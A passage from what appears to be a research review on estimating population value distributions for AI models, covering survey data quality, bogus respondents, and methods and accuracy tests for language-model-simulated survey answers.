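The seventh wave of the World Values Survey ran from 2017 to 2022, and organisers closed it in April 2024 after adding India and Uzbekistan (European Values Study, *New dataset versions*). A joint file with the European Values Study, a sister project, holds more than 156,000 respondents from 92 countries and regions. The eighth wave began in January 2024 and aims for more than 80 countries, but national teams have to raise their own funds (World Values Survey, 2025). It was scheduled to end in 2026, but *Tracking the Pulse of the People* (Alexander, 2022), a project report on the South African survey, now gives the end of 2028 as the completion date. The latest complete worldwide data are therefore at least three years old, and nine years old in some countries.

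The European Social Survey runs every two years. Its latest complete round, the eleventh, dates from 2023–24 and covers 31 countries, according to the University of Latvia's *European Social Survey Round 11 Data Now Available* (2025). Round 12 began in September 2025. *Delivering the European Social Survey's mixed-mode round* (Hanson, Fitzgerald and Reece, 2026) describes how the survey is moving from face-to-face interviews to questionnaires that people fill in alone, online or on paper. In 28 of the 31 countries, the organisers are using both methods, each with about half the sample, to measure the difference. They planned to release the data in November 2026 and April 2027.

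In the United Kingdom, the response rate by the end of January 2026, before fieldwork had finished, was 39% for the questionnaires and 28% for the interviews, according to UKRI's *European Social Survey Round 12 Data collection update January 2026* (2026). However, a higher response rate does not ensure a better sample. Hanson and colleagues' early results suggest that in many countries the questionnaires overrepresent educated people more than the interviews do, and that they often underrepresent non-citizens.

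### Bogus respondents

Some respondents to opt-in surveys also make no effort to answer truthfully and only want the reward. Pew calls them bogus respondents. It calculates that someone using AI to fill in the forms through five bot accounts could earn $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys that pay a dollar each. A member of Pew's own panel could earn about $22, since nobody can sign up for it or hold several accounts.

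Pew's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested three ways to remove such people. Pew surveyed 11,114 opt-in respondents just after the 2024 presidential election. One method used trap questions, such as whether respondents had visited the International Space Station (10% said yes) or used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had made up (6%). Another was a commercial prescreening service, which checks for suspicious answers and devices before the survey starts. The third kept only people whose name and address matched a record in a national voter file.

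| Screening method | Share removed | Said yes to 10 or more of 15 questions | Average effect of answer order | Presidential vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 7 points | Tie |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 3 points | Harris +3 |
| Prescreening | 48% | 2% | 4 points | Harris +6 |
| Voter file | 64% | 12% | 9 points | Harris +7 |

Hardly anyone could truthfully say yes to ten of the 15 questions, so the third column is a rough measure of how many bogus respondents remain. The fourth column shows how many more people chose an answer when it was listed first, the same fault that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in small language models. Trap questions and prescreening reduced both problems considerably. Voter-file matching made them worse, mainly because it removed everyone who declined to give a name and address, most of whom were genuine respondents.

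Yet every method made the estimate of the vote less accurate. Donald Trump won by about 2 points, so the tie in the unscreened sample was close. Mercer's explanation is that the genuine respondents included too many Harris supporters, while the bogus ones tended to say they had voted for the winner, and these two errors had been cancelling out. A sample can therefore match a known result because its errors cancel out, and its other answers may still be wrong.

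Bogus respondents do the most damage to value-distribution priors by distorting the estimates for particular groups. They disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers are often looking for such people. Without screening, changing the order of the answers moved the results for Hispanic adults by 12 points on average, but for adults over 65 by only 3. A developer using these data could mistake careless answers for a difference in values between ethnic groups.

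### Measurement error

Even honest respondents can give misleading answers. Measurement error is the gap between what a person thinks and what the survey records, and surveying more people will not remove it if the errors tend to be in the same direction.

Survey estimates often differ because the questions are worded differently. Roser compares five recent probability-sample surveys of American views on AI. When Pew asked whether people were more excited or more concerned and offered a middle answer, 37% chose the middle answer and 9% said they were more excited. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% said more good. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, so the direction of opinion is fairly secure, but the size of the positive minority, which a prior needs, is less certain.

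Analysts also have to decide how to count people who say "don't know". Suppose that 45% support a policy, 35% oppose it and 20% have no opinion. Support is 45% if the last group stays in the total, but a 56% majority if the analyst leaves it out. Both treatments are common. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) reanalyses a well-known MRP study of same-sex marriage that grouped people with no opinion with opponents. *WorldValuesBench* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024), a dataset for testing language models on the World Values Survey, treats "don't know" as missing, which tends to make the public look more opinionated than it is.

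Some people change their answers to make a good impression, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. Having an interviewer ask the questions in person can make this more likely, and Hanson and colleagues say one advantage of questionnaires is that they avoid interviewer effects. In the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, Americans answered online or by telephone, while people in most other countries were interviewed in person. This difference in method could account for part of the measured gap between, say, Americans and Egyptians on a sensitive subject.

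Translation is another source of error, since a word like "freedom" or "God" may not mean exactly the same thing in two languages. The World Values Survey requires a translation into every language spoken by at least 15% of a country's population, and checks each translation in several stages. Speakers of smaller languages may have to answer in a second language. From its next round, the European Social Survey will include a language model's draft among the versions its translators compare. If such drafts carry over the model's typical phrasing, they could slightly affect the data researchers later use to judge models.

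Finally, some respondents have no opinion on a question and make one up when asked. Political scientists call these answers non-attitudes. Order effects are an imperfect sign of them, because carelessness produces the same pattern. In Mercer's unscreened data, 43% opposed letting undocumented immigrants stay legally when that answer came first and 34% when it came second. Screening respondents with trap questions reduced the 9-point gap to 4 points. Researchers cannot tell from a single survey whether a population has firm, opposing views or many people are guessing. Asking the same people again some months later would help, because firm opinions should mostly stay the same. A standing panel makes this possible.

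### Why separate questions are not enough

Even perfect percentages for every question would leave out something that a prior over people needs. Suppose that 60% of a population want chatbots to be cautious about medicine and 60% want them to be cautious about politics. These figures are marginal distributions, one for each question. The joint distribution gives the share of people with each combination of answers, and the two marginals are compatible with very different ones:

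| Overlap between the two groups | Cautious on both | Medicine only | Politics only | Neither | Chance that a person cautious on medicine is also cautious on politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible | 60% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Independent answers | 36% | 24% | 24% | 16% | 60% |
| Smallest possible | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 33% |

If the shares for two answers are p and q, the share of people who give both must lie between p + q − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and the smaller of p and q. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. For example, if 60% of people want caution about medicine and 60% want caution about politics, between 20% and 60% want both. When an assistant learns that a new user wants caution about medicine, its estimate that the user also wants caution about politics should rise to 100% if the overlap is 60%, stay at 60% if the answers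 are independent, and fall to 33% if the overlap is 20%. An assistant that treats the questions as independent can't use one answer to predict another, which defeats much of the purpose of having a prior.

MRP has the same problem with demographic data. It needs the number of people in every cell, but census offices often publish only tables of two or three characteristics at a time to protect privacy. One common solution is raking, which takes the joint distribution from a survey and rescales it repeatedly until its totals match the census. Its accuracy depends on how well the survey captured the relationships between characteristics. Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, instead calculates the lowest and highest MRP estimates that are consistent with the published tables. On a selection of Swiss referendums, the range was narrow enough to separate areas of high and low support. The range may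 not be as narrow for opinions, and in the example above it runs from 33% to 100%.

Surveys collect joint data. The World Values Survey file has one row per person and one column per question, so anyone can count how often two answers occur together. But the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of questions. Twenty yes-or-no questions have 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, about eleven times the 94,728 respondents in the version of the seventh wave that Zhao and colleagues used.

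*Multivariate MRP* (Goplerud and Auslen, 2025) extends MRP to a few questions at once by treating each combination of answers as a single answer. For example, party (Democrat, Republican or independent) and a yes-or-no policy question become one question with six answers. They note that state-level data already run short with two or three questions, so the model has to share information between groups. For dozens of questions, researchers need a stronger simplification, such as the five value types in *Do LLMs Have Values?* or the correlated bell curves of Kim and colleagues. Each replaces missing data with an assumption about how values are related.

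Much AI research discards the connections between a person's answers from the start. OpinionQA compares models with people one question at a time. Zhao and colleagues turn the World Values Survey into more than 20 million examples, each pairing a person's background with one of their answers. A language model could predict each answer as well as the background allows without capturing which opinions the same person tends to hold.

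## How can a language model predict opinions that no survey has measured?

A developer may want to know how Americans think a chatbot should discuss euthanasia, but probably no pollster has asked. Surveys can include only a limited number of questions because respondents get tired and interviews cost money. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, note that most questions in long-running national surveys appear only once or twice. Even the General Social Survey (GSS), which has tracked American opinion since 1972, tends to add a question only after a social change has attracted public interest. Researchers therefore use language models to estimate the missing answers, hoping that a model trained on large amounts of text has learned much about who believes what.

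Predicting people's answers to a question is much harder when no survey has ever asked it. Kim and Lee trained a system on 68,846 people's answers to 3,699 GSS questions, each reduced to yes or no. The system used a language model to represent each question's wording as numbers. Their accuracy score is the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen "yes" above a randomly chosen "no", so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When the GSS had asked a question in some years but not others, the system scored 0.862 for the missing years. When Kim and Lee hid every answer to a question, it scored 0.701.

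### Three ways to read a distribution out of a model

The three ways to read an opinion distribution out of a model measure different things. One is to look up the probabilities of the answer letters, as Santurkar and colleagues did for OpinionQA. This takes a single run and measures how likely the model itself is to give each answer in that format, including any bias towards the letter A.

Another option is to have the model answer many times as a respondent and count the results. If each reply is a single letter and the researcher doesn't change the sampling settings, each letter's share of the replies will converge on its probability, so this method measures the same thing more slowly. The two methods give different results when the model writes freely. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, models reply to an interviewer without seeing the answer options, and a second model assigns each reply to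 an option. Meister and colleagues instead request 30 answers in one reply, so each answer can depend on the earlier ones. Thirty answers give only a rough estimate, since even 30 draws from the true distribution would differ from it by an average total variation distance of 0.115.

The third option is to ask the model what percentage of the population would choose each answer. This measures the model's prediction of other people's answers rather than the answer it would give itself.

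Meister and colleagues show the difference with a coin. They told models how biased a coin was and asked for a flip. The probabilities that the models gave to heads and tails were far from the bias stated in the prompt, while sequences of 30 flips and stated percentages came much closer. Survey questions produced the same pattern. The table shows the average total variation distance from the human answers, over questions about politics, global values and interest in books:

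| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in one reply | Letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Predicting an equal share for every answer, which uses no information about opinion, would give an error of 0.363. The letter probabilities did worse than this equal split, and GPT-4's stated percentages reduced its error by a little over a third.

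These models had all been through preference training or something like it, and *Emulate or Estimate?* finds that such tuning has a large effect on accuracy. It compares three open models before and after tuning on 59 Pew questions about the economy. Tuning the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model reduced the error of its stated percentages, measured by total variation, from 0.223 to 0.185 but raised the error of its interview answers from 0.274 to 0.427. Interview answers got worse for all three models, and stated percentages improved for two. Assuming an equal split among the answer options gave an error of 0.271, so even the untuned Olmo model's interview answers were no better than that. They were better by Wasserstein distance (0.443 against 0.582), which means their mistakes tended to fall on neighbouring answers. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer commercial model, had an error of 0.142 when it stated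 percentages.

This helps explain why studies of simulated respondents seem to contradict each other so much, since most of the negative results come from tuned models playing a role. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also finds that most general-purpose models do better when they state percentages, while models trained on human behaviour data tend to do better when sampled. The gap also appears in travel choices. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a Llama model repeatedly chose the same very few destinations when asked for one at a time, but named 34 or 35 when it stated a whole distribution.

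Stated percentages also have a drawback, which *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) describes. The study asked three models to predict how people in 66 countries and regions would answer the World Values Survey. On 37% of questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the one with the highest letter probability, which is the answer the model would give. The two readouts were about equally good at picking the public's favourite answer. Stated percentages matched the survey better because they were spread across the options, as human answers are, whereas letter probabilities were concentrated on one or two. The objection about evenly divided groups therefore applies here too. Of the 66 countries and regions, Mongolia was the second-closest match to one Olmo model's stated percentages, which Liu and colleagues attribute to Mongolians' nearly even split on many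 questions.

Their remedy is to mix the two distributions:

D = w × D_letters + (1 − w) × D_stated.

Suppose the letter probabilities are (0.9, 0.1, 0) and the stated shares are (0.30, 0.45, 0.25). With w = 0.2, the mixture is (0.42, 0.38, 0.20), which has the same favourite as the letter probabilities but is still fairly spread out. Over six models and three datasets, mixing raised agreement on the favourite answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it also raised the distance from human opinion from 0.288 to 0.338. That trade-off is reasonable if the aim is to describe how a model behaves, but not if the aim is to estimate a population's opinions, because matching the model's own answer does not make the estimate more accurate.

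A developer who needs a prior should therefore usually ask for percentages. If the application needs individual simulated answers, ordinary software can draw them at random from those percentages. Training may also close the gap. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trained a model to draw answers in the proportions given in its prompt and reduced the error on simulated draws from an urn by 80–91%.

### Fine-tuning on survey results

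Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower task. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, did this with 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel and the answers of 22 groups of Americans. One example gives the model the group "people living in the South" and asks how likely it is these days that a woman will lose a job or promotion to an equally or less qualified man. The options run from "very likely" to "very unlikely", plus a refusal. The model's letter probabilities are its prediction, and training moves them towards Southerners' actual answers by minimizing

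L(θ) = average over q and g of Σₐ p_H(a | q, g) × ln[p_H(a | q, g) / p_θ(a | q, g)].

Here q is a question, g is a group, a is an answer, p_H is the share of the group that gave that answer, p_θ is the model's probability for it, and θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. It heavily penalizes a model that gives almost no probability to an answer many people choose. If a group splits (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), a model that predicts (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has a loss of about 1.28, while one that predicts an equal split has a loss of about 0.07. Training on this formula therefore discourages the overconfidence that makes letter probabilities a poor readout. It also turns those probabilities into a forecast of the group's answers rather than a measure of the model's own inclination.

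Suh and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on OpinionQA questions held out of the training data. With the best prompt, Llama-3-70B's predictions had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.138 from the survey responses, and fine-tuning reduced this to 0.094. Predicting an equal split among the answers scored 0.178. Two samples from the same population differed by 0.031, which is about as well as any method could do, so fine-tuning closed about 40% of the gap between the best prompt and that limit. On 133 questions from the GSS, which a different organisation runs, fine-tuning reduced the distance from 0.160 to 0.096. Training on a quarter of the data gave 72% to 78% of the improvement in the three smaller models they tested.

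Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, applied the same loss to whole countries. They trained seven models on 150 World Values Survey questions from 46 countries. For one Llama model, average similarity to the real answers rose from 0.613 to 0.823, where 1 is a perfect match. As a control, they replaced the country named in each test prompt with a random one, and the fine-tuned Llama model still scored 0.786. Across the seven models, between about half and nine-tenths of the improvement remained when the country name was wrong. Much of what the models learned was evidently how survey answers are usually spread, which is useful but not specific to any country. The predictions also varied less from country to country than the real answers did.

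Suh and colleagues have better evidence that their model uses the group label. The further apart two groups of Americans are in education, the more their survey answers differ. The fine-tuned model's predictions reproduced this pattern, even for education levels missing from the training data, while the original model's predictions did not.

Fine-tuning does not always help. In *PALMs* (Dey, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), an existing model trained on cultural survey data matched Americans worse than an ordinary Llama model did, scoring 0.480 against 0.522. Dey and colleagues suspect that training on answers alone can narrow the range of a model's responses. They instead trained on people's choices between chatbot replies, together with generated explanations that appealed to values, personality and moral beliefs, and report an average improvement of 8.59% over the best alternative in five countries.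 *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports an extreme case of narrowing, in which a survey-tuned model gave the same answer every time to a question that divides real people. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found that, on new survey questions, fine-tuning improved predictions of how much people disagree but not of their average answer.

Accurate percentages for each question do not show which answers go together, so simulated people based on them can be implausible. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) addresses this with two fine-tuned models. One learns the share of people who give each answer. The other learns from complete questionnaires to predict each of a person's answers from the ones before, and generates whole simulated respondents. A final step, called raking, gives some of these respondents more weight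 than others until the totals match the first model's shares. On European Social Survey questions about values, in countries left out of training, it reduced the error for combinations of answers from 0.039 to 0.009 and left the error for single questions at 0.014.

### Calibration with a few known answers

Another approach takes less computation because it corrects the model's output without changing the model. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) take questions with both a model distribution and a real one, and fit a regression that converts the model's share for an answer into a corrected share. They then apply the regression to new questions and rescale the corrected shares to add up to 1.

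In their example, people say how much they trust doctors and nurses. The model predicts (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0) for "a lot", "some", "not much" and "not at all", and the real distribution is (0.25, 0.5, 0.1, 0.15). Suppose the regression has learned the rule "0.15 plus 0.4 times the model's share". The corrected prediction is (0.39, 0.23, 0.23, 0.15), and the total variation distance falls from 0.45 to 0.27. A rule based only on the shares can correct overconfidence, but it cannot identify "some" as the most popular answer, because the model gave "some" and "not much" the same share.

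Kambhatla and colleagues tested 15 models on 92 questions from three surveys. Calibration raised the match with human answers by an average of 16.3 points out of 100, and one to ten known distributions were enough to fit it. Most of the improvement came from the weaker readouts. When the prompt mentioned no group, the five main models improved from 64.0 to 84.6 with repeated answers and from 80.1 to 85.1 with stated percentages, so the choice of readout hardly mattered after calibration. Describing the group in the prompt made little difference by comparison. Calibration made the match worse for some groups.

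### Retrieving related survey questions

An existing survey may include a similar question. *Evidence-based Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models* (Pham, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Evi-DA that looks up related items in the World Values Survey. As an invented example, suppose a developer wants to know how Germans would feel about a robot caring for an elderly relative, with the answers "comfortable", "unsure" and "uncomfortable".

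Evi-DA compares the new question's wording with every item in the survey, takes the ten most similar and drops any that too few Germans answered. It might find one item about whether technology improves the world and another about children's duty to care for their parents. For each item, it retrieves the distribution of German answers and a profile of the people who chose each answer. The profile rates them low, medium or high on eight scales devised by the political scientist Christian Welzel. Four scales measure how secular people are, as opposed to deferential to tradition and sacred norms, and the other four measure support for autonomy, equality, free choice and having a say.

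The language model then reads this evidence and predicts a profile for each of the three new answers. It might rate people who would be "comfortable" as high on the secular scales and medium on autonomy. It then uses these profiles and the retrieved distributions to predict percentages, such as 35% comfortable, 25% unsure and 40% uncomfortable. If a survey later found 30%, 20% and 50%, the total variation distance would be 0.10. To train the model, Pham and colleagues hide a survey item with a known answer and reward the model for getting the profiles and the percentages right.

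They tested six open models on 200 questions that Pew and YouGov released in 2025, on subjects that the World Values Survey does not cover, such as music and food. They measured error as Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1. The average error was 0.39 for letter probabilities, 0.36 for stated percentages, 0.30 for fine-tuning with Cao and colleagues' method and 0.23 for Evi-DA. Removing the retrieved evidence from Evi-DA hurt it most, raising the error to 0.44. That is worse than asking for percentages, so the value profiles don't help on their own. Removing the profiles raised the error to about 0.34. Training added almost nothing on these questions, as the untrained version scored 0.24.

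Suh and colleagues got worse results with a simpler version of the idea. When they put the five most similar questions and their answer distributions in the prompt, Llama-3-70B did worse than with no examples (0.166 against 0.138, where lower is better). They suggest that the required output format may partly explain this. They also used models without instruction tuning, which are generally worse at stating percentages, so the two results may not conflict.

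### Building a population out of groups or value profiles

The methods described so far predict a group's answers in a single step. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) first divides a country into groups, much as poststratification does, but uses a language model in place of respondents. The system always groups people by age and gender, and a model chooses which of education, religion and ethnicity are also relevant to the question. The system estimates each group's size by multiplying published population shares, as if the characteristics were independent, because few countries publish figures for combinations of them. For each group, a model writes several different perspectives, and each perspective yields a distribution over the answers. The system averages these distributions within each group and then across groups.

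This approach was more accurate than Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines models trained on text from different communities, across four models and 28,763 combinations of country and question. The error was 8.4% to 26.4% lower, a range that includes a separate analysis of health and environment questions. Having several perspectives per group mattered most on the full set of questions. Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting by population share (for example, an error of 0.268 against 0.275 with one Qwen model). If the group estimates and group sizes were correct, population weights would be more accurate. But Wu and colleagues found that the estimates were worse for larger groups, so population weights amplified the worst errors. Equal weights therefore compensate for faulty group estimates, and a developer should not expect them to work elsewhere.

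Demographic labels are only loosely related to values. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) instead sample real World Values Survey respondents from the target country. They turn each person's answers to a core set of value questions into a short description, have the model answer other questions as that person, and average the probabilities it assigns to each answer letter. They compared this method with prompts that named only the country or gave demographic details, using 12 models and 10 countries. Value descriptions predicted the average answer best in most combinations of model and country, and helped most in countries such as Ghana that are probably underrepresented in training data.

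The simulated answers were still much less varied than real ones. The usual remedy is to flatten the distribution, but this also drags the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore use

qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × e^(βrₖ),

where pₖ is the original probability of answer k, rₖ is its position on the scale, T controls the flattening and β is whatever number restores the original average. Suppose that a model gives the five points of a scale probabilities of 0.01, 0.04, 0.15, 0.75 and 0.05, for an average of 3.79. Flattening alone, with T = 2, lowers the average to 3.51. With the correction, the average stays at 3.79 while the top answer's share falls from 75% to 54%. They choose T using other questions with known answers, and report that the corrected distributions come much closer to human variety.

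### New questions, new groups and new countries

"Unmeasured" can mean that nobody has asked the question, that nobody has asked this group, or that no survey has reached the country. The papers test different combinations of these:

| Paper | Method | New questions | New groups within a country | New countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Yes, including another survey | Yes | No |
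| Cao and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Yes, including another survey | No | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | Fine-tuning and reweighting | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kambhatla and colleagues | Calibration | Yes | No | No |
| Pham and colleagues | Retrieval | Yes | No | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Group perspectives | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Abels and colleagues | Value personas | Yes | No | No |

Wu and colleagues' method has a "yes" in every column because it uses only population statistics and no survey answers. Evi-DA and the value personas both need survey answers from the target country, so neither could be applied unchanged to a country that the World Values Survey has never covered.

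New groups seem to be the easiest to predict. Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama-2-7B closed about 47% of the gap between prompting and the best achievable score for groups in its training data, and about 45% for age groups that were not. Models also predict answers from new countries fairly well if the question was in the training data. Cao and colleagues' Llama model scored 0.881 on questions from its training data in African countries that had been left out, but 0.777 on new questions in countries it was trained on. Huang and colleagues also found new countries easier than new questions on the European Social Survey, with an error of 0.014 for new countries, 0.024 for new questions and 0.038 for both at once. This makes sense, because dozens of countries' answers to a question are good evidence of how another country will answer it.

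A developer using a value-distribution prior to write rules for chatbots mostly needs answers to new questions, about situations that older surveys did not anticipate. But some of the questions used to test predictions are less new than they seem. Huang and colleagues tested on questions about different values from those in the training questions, but both sets came from the same 21-item scale. Published results for older polls may be in a language model's training text, so Pham and colleagues collected questions from 2025.

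## How accurate are simulated survey answers?

A prior built from predicted answers can only be as accurate as the predictions. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, published by Pew on 30 September 2026, Smith and colleagues compared high-quality polls with surveys of "digital twins", simulated respondents modelled on particular people. The simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. According to the report's results chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

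Simulated answers that are nearly unanimous are a particular problem for a Bayesian prior. They leave some types of user with a share close to zero, so an assistant needs extra evidence to recognize those users.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Verasight, an American polling firm, has published a series of similar tests. It sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in simulations failing. Pew also runs surveys, and believes that measuring public opinion requires speaking to the public. But both publish their methods, and academic studies have found many of the same faults in simulated answers.

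*Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), Verasight's first report, gave language models the demographic traits and party of real respondents and had the models answer as those people. The simulated percentage for an answer differed from the human percentage by an average of 4 to 23 points, depending on the model. Errors for demographic groups averaged 8 points in that report, but a later Verasight summary puts them at 10, and at up to 30 for the smallest groups. On an unfamiliar question about zoning rules for housing, the simulation put the wrong side ahead and produced almost no "don't know" answers.

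The 4-point figure applies to familiar political questions. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, tested GPT-5.2 on 52 questions submitted by pollsters and market researchers. The average error was 14.5 points overall, 12.1 for politics and 23.4 for health care. The simulation came within 3.4 points on whether capitalism is working for the average American, but missed by 33 on whether employers respect online degrees. They conclude that simulation works best when the media discuss a topic a lot and people's answers follow party lines. Pollsters already ask many such questions. A question about how a chatbot should discuss euthanasia may be more like the one about online degrees.

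Verasight then tried to build the best simulation it could, described in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026). The researchers drew 1,000 profiles from census data and used regressions on about 15,000 real interviews to predict each profile's party, ideology, past vote, view of personal finances and news habits. For each profile, GPT-5.4 estimated the probability of each answer to 16 questions, and the researchers weighted the results as they would an ordinary poll.

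The average error was 6.6 points, the same as a perfectly random sample of about 35 people would have on an evenly divided yes-or-no question. The error was only 1.8 points for voting intention in the congressional elections and 2.1 for approval of Donald Trump, close to what a real poll of 1,000 people would achieve. But it was 12.8 points for how much people had heard about the American strike on Venezuela, which happened after the model's training. Increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because the respondents all share the model's mistakes. The method was not especially cheap either, since Morris and colleagues price the 15,000 interviews at $65,000 to $70,000.

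Converted to total variation distance for comparison with the previous section, the errors are about 0.14 on the 16-question test and about 0.43 on the 52-question test. Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as the simulation in the 16-question test when it just stated percentages for Pew's questions about the economy. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but the elaborate simulation has no obvious advantage over asking a good model directly. The 52-question test took a single answer from each simulated person instead of probabilities, which may explain part of its much larger error.

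Most of these tests use questions whose answers, or something close to them, could have been in the model's training data. For instance, Argyle and colleagues reported in 2023 that simulated respondents matched 90% of real people's votes, but those votes were from past elections. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026) avoids this problem by finalizing its forecasts five weeks before the vote. Across 14 races, GPT-6 Sol missed the margin between the two parties by an average of 8.3 points, with large misses weighted more heavily, compared with 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day. The simulation predicted the winner correctly in nine races and the polls did so in ten.

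The result is closer than Verasight's headline suggests. An 8.3-point error in the margin is an error of only about 4 points in each party's share. The simulation leaned too Republican by 5.7 points and the polls by 3.8. Without that lean, their errors would be about 6.0 and 5.1 points, and 14 races are too few to show that such a small difference is real. Elections are also an easy case because past votes and party membership predict them well.

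Companies that sell simulations report better results. In a study of the vendor Electric Twin, the simulated answers fell within the range of several human samples on most questions, according to CMOtech UK. But voting intention differed by as much as 20 points between the human samples, so falling within their range was not a demanding test. This variation also shows that the human benchmark is uncertain, so some of the error that Verasight attributes to its simulations may come from its own panel.

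### Why group errors can cancel out

A simulation can get the national figure right while being wrong about every group in the nation. Suppose that a country has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and that 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans support a rule for chatbots:

| | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone | Chance that a supporter is a Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real opinion | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
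| Simulation that shrinks the gap | 65% | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Simulation that exaggerates the gap | 95% | 5% | 50% | 95% |

Both simulations get the national figure exactly right and both parties wrong by 15 points. The overall error is the sum of the groups' errors, each multiplied by the group's share of the population:

overall error = Σ_g (share of group g) × (simulated support in g − real support in g).

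When group results are combined into a national figure, errors in opposite directions cancel out. The national error therefore can't be larger than the average size of the group errors, weighted by population, so some increase in error from national to group figures is just arithmetic. In real polls, group figures are also less accurate because they rest on fewer people. A simulation can have as many respondents per group as the researcher wants, so its group errors come almost entirely from the model and the profiles.

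In the test by Morris and colleagues, the average error rose from 6.6 points overall to 10.4 for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. The simulated partisans' answers were too close to an even split, as in the table's middle row. In the Senate test, simulated respondents got the direction of most demographic differences right but likewise understated their size. Pew, by contrast, found that simulations exaggerate differences between groups.

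How researchers get answers from the model may explain the contradiction. A model that must choose one answer for each person will tend to pick the stereotypical one, which exaggerates group differences. A model that states probabilities can allow for some Democrats opposing the rule, but it may assign them too much probability and so understate group differences. Verasight's first simulation fits this explanation, since it took single answers and exaggerated both sides of the zoning question. Whatever the cause, developers can't correct group figures by assuming that simulations always err in one direction.

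### Rare groups and the order of the prompt

Companies sometimes promote simulated respondents as a way to reach people pollsters struggle to find. Shor, Kennedy and Austin's *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (2026) tested simulated respondents on 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans. The best model, Claude 3 Haiku, matched 72% of individual answers and made 35% fewer mistakes than always guessing the majority's answer would have.

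The test of small groups used an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its average error was 10 points for all 17,673 respondents, 27 points for the 121 Black Republicans, and 30 points for Republicans as a whole. By this measure, belonging to a rare group mattered less than being a Republican. But the simulation correctly predicted which side the majority of Black Republicans took on only half the issues, little better than chance, compared with 80% for all Republicans. Newer models were also less accurate for Republicans, who had the largest typical error of the three party groups for every model compared except GPT-5 mini.

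Shor and colleagues attribute much of the error to partisan stereotypes, because the models gave party far more influence over people's opinions than it really has. This may be why simulations do well on presidential approval, where party does predict the answer.

The order of the facts in the prompt also affected the simulated answers. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo identically worded facts about 200 people in 100 random orders. Support for a policy differed by 6 to 20 points between the lowest and highest runs, depending on the question, though the standard deviation across runs was only 1 to 4 points. Developers can remove most of this variation by averaging over several orders, but if they use only one, they cannot tell where in the range the result falls.

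### Digital twins of particular people

Giving the model much more information about each person should make the simulation rely less on stereotypes. An early dataset, Twin-2K-500, covers more than 2,000 people who each answered over 500 questions. Simulated versions of these people, or "twins", matched 72% of the answers withheld from the model. People don't always give the same answer when asked a question twice, and dividing the twins' accuracy by the rate at which people matched their own answers gave 88%. Another team built twins of over 1,000 people from interviews and reported 85% on the same kind of measure.

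*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found less favorable results when it compared people with their digital twins on 164 outcomes. The twins were about 75% accurate, but their answers correlated at only about 0.2 with those of the people they represented. According to a summary by Scimex, the detailed twins were only slightly more accurate than a generic chatbot persona.

Simulated answers can have high accuracy but low correlation with real ones. If 75% of people say yes to a question, a twin that always says yes will be right 75% of the time without capturing any differences between people. For a value-distribution prior, correlation is more informative than accuracy, because a twin that mostly reproduces the average does little to help an assistant predict how one user differs from it.

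### Links between answers

A prior over people also needs to capture how their answers to different questions correlate. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* shows that models can match people's answers to individual questions without reproducing these correlations.

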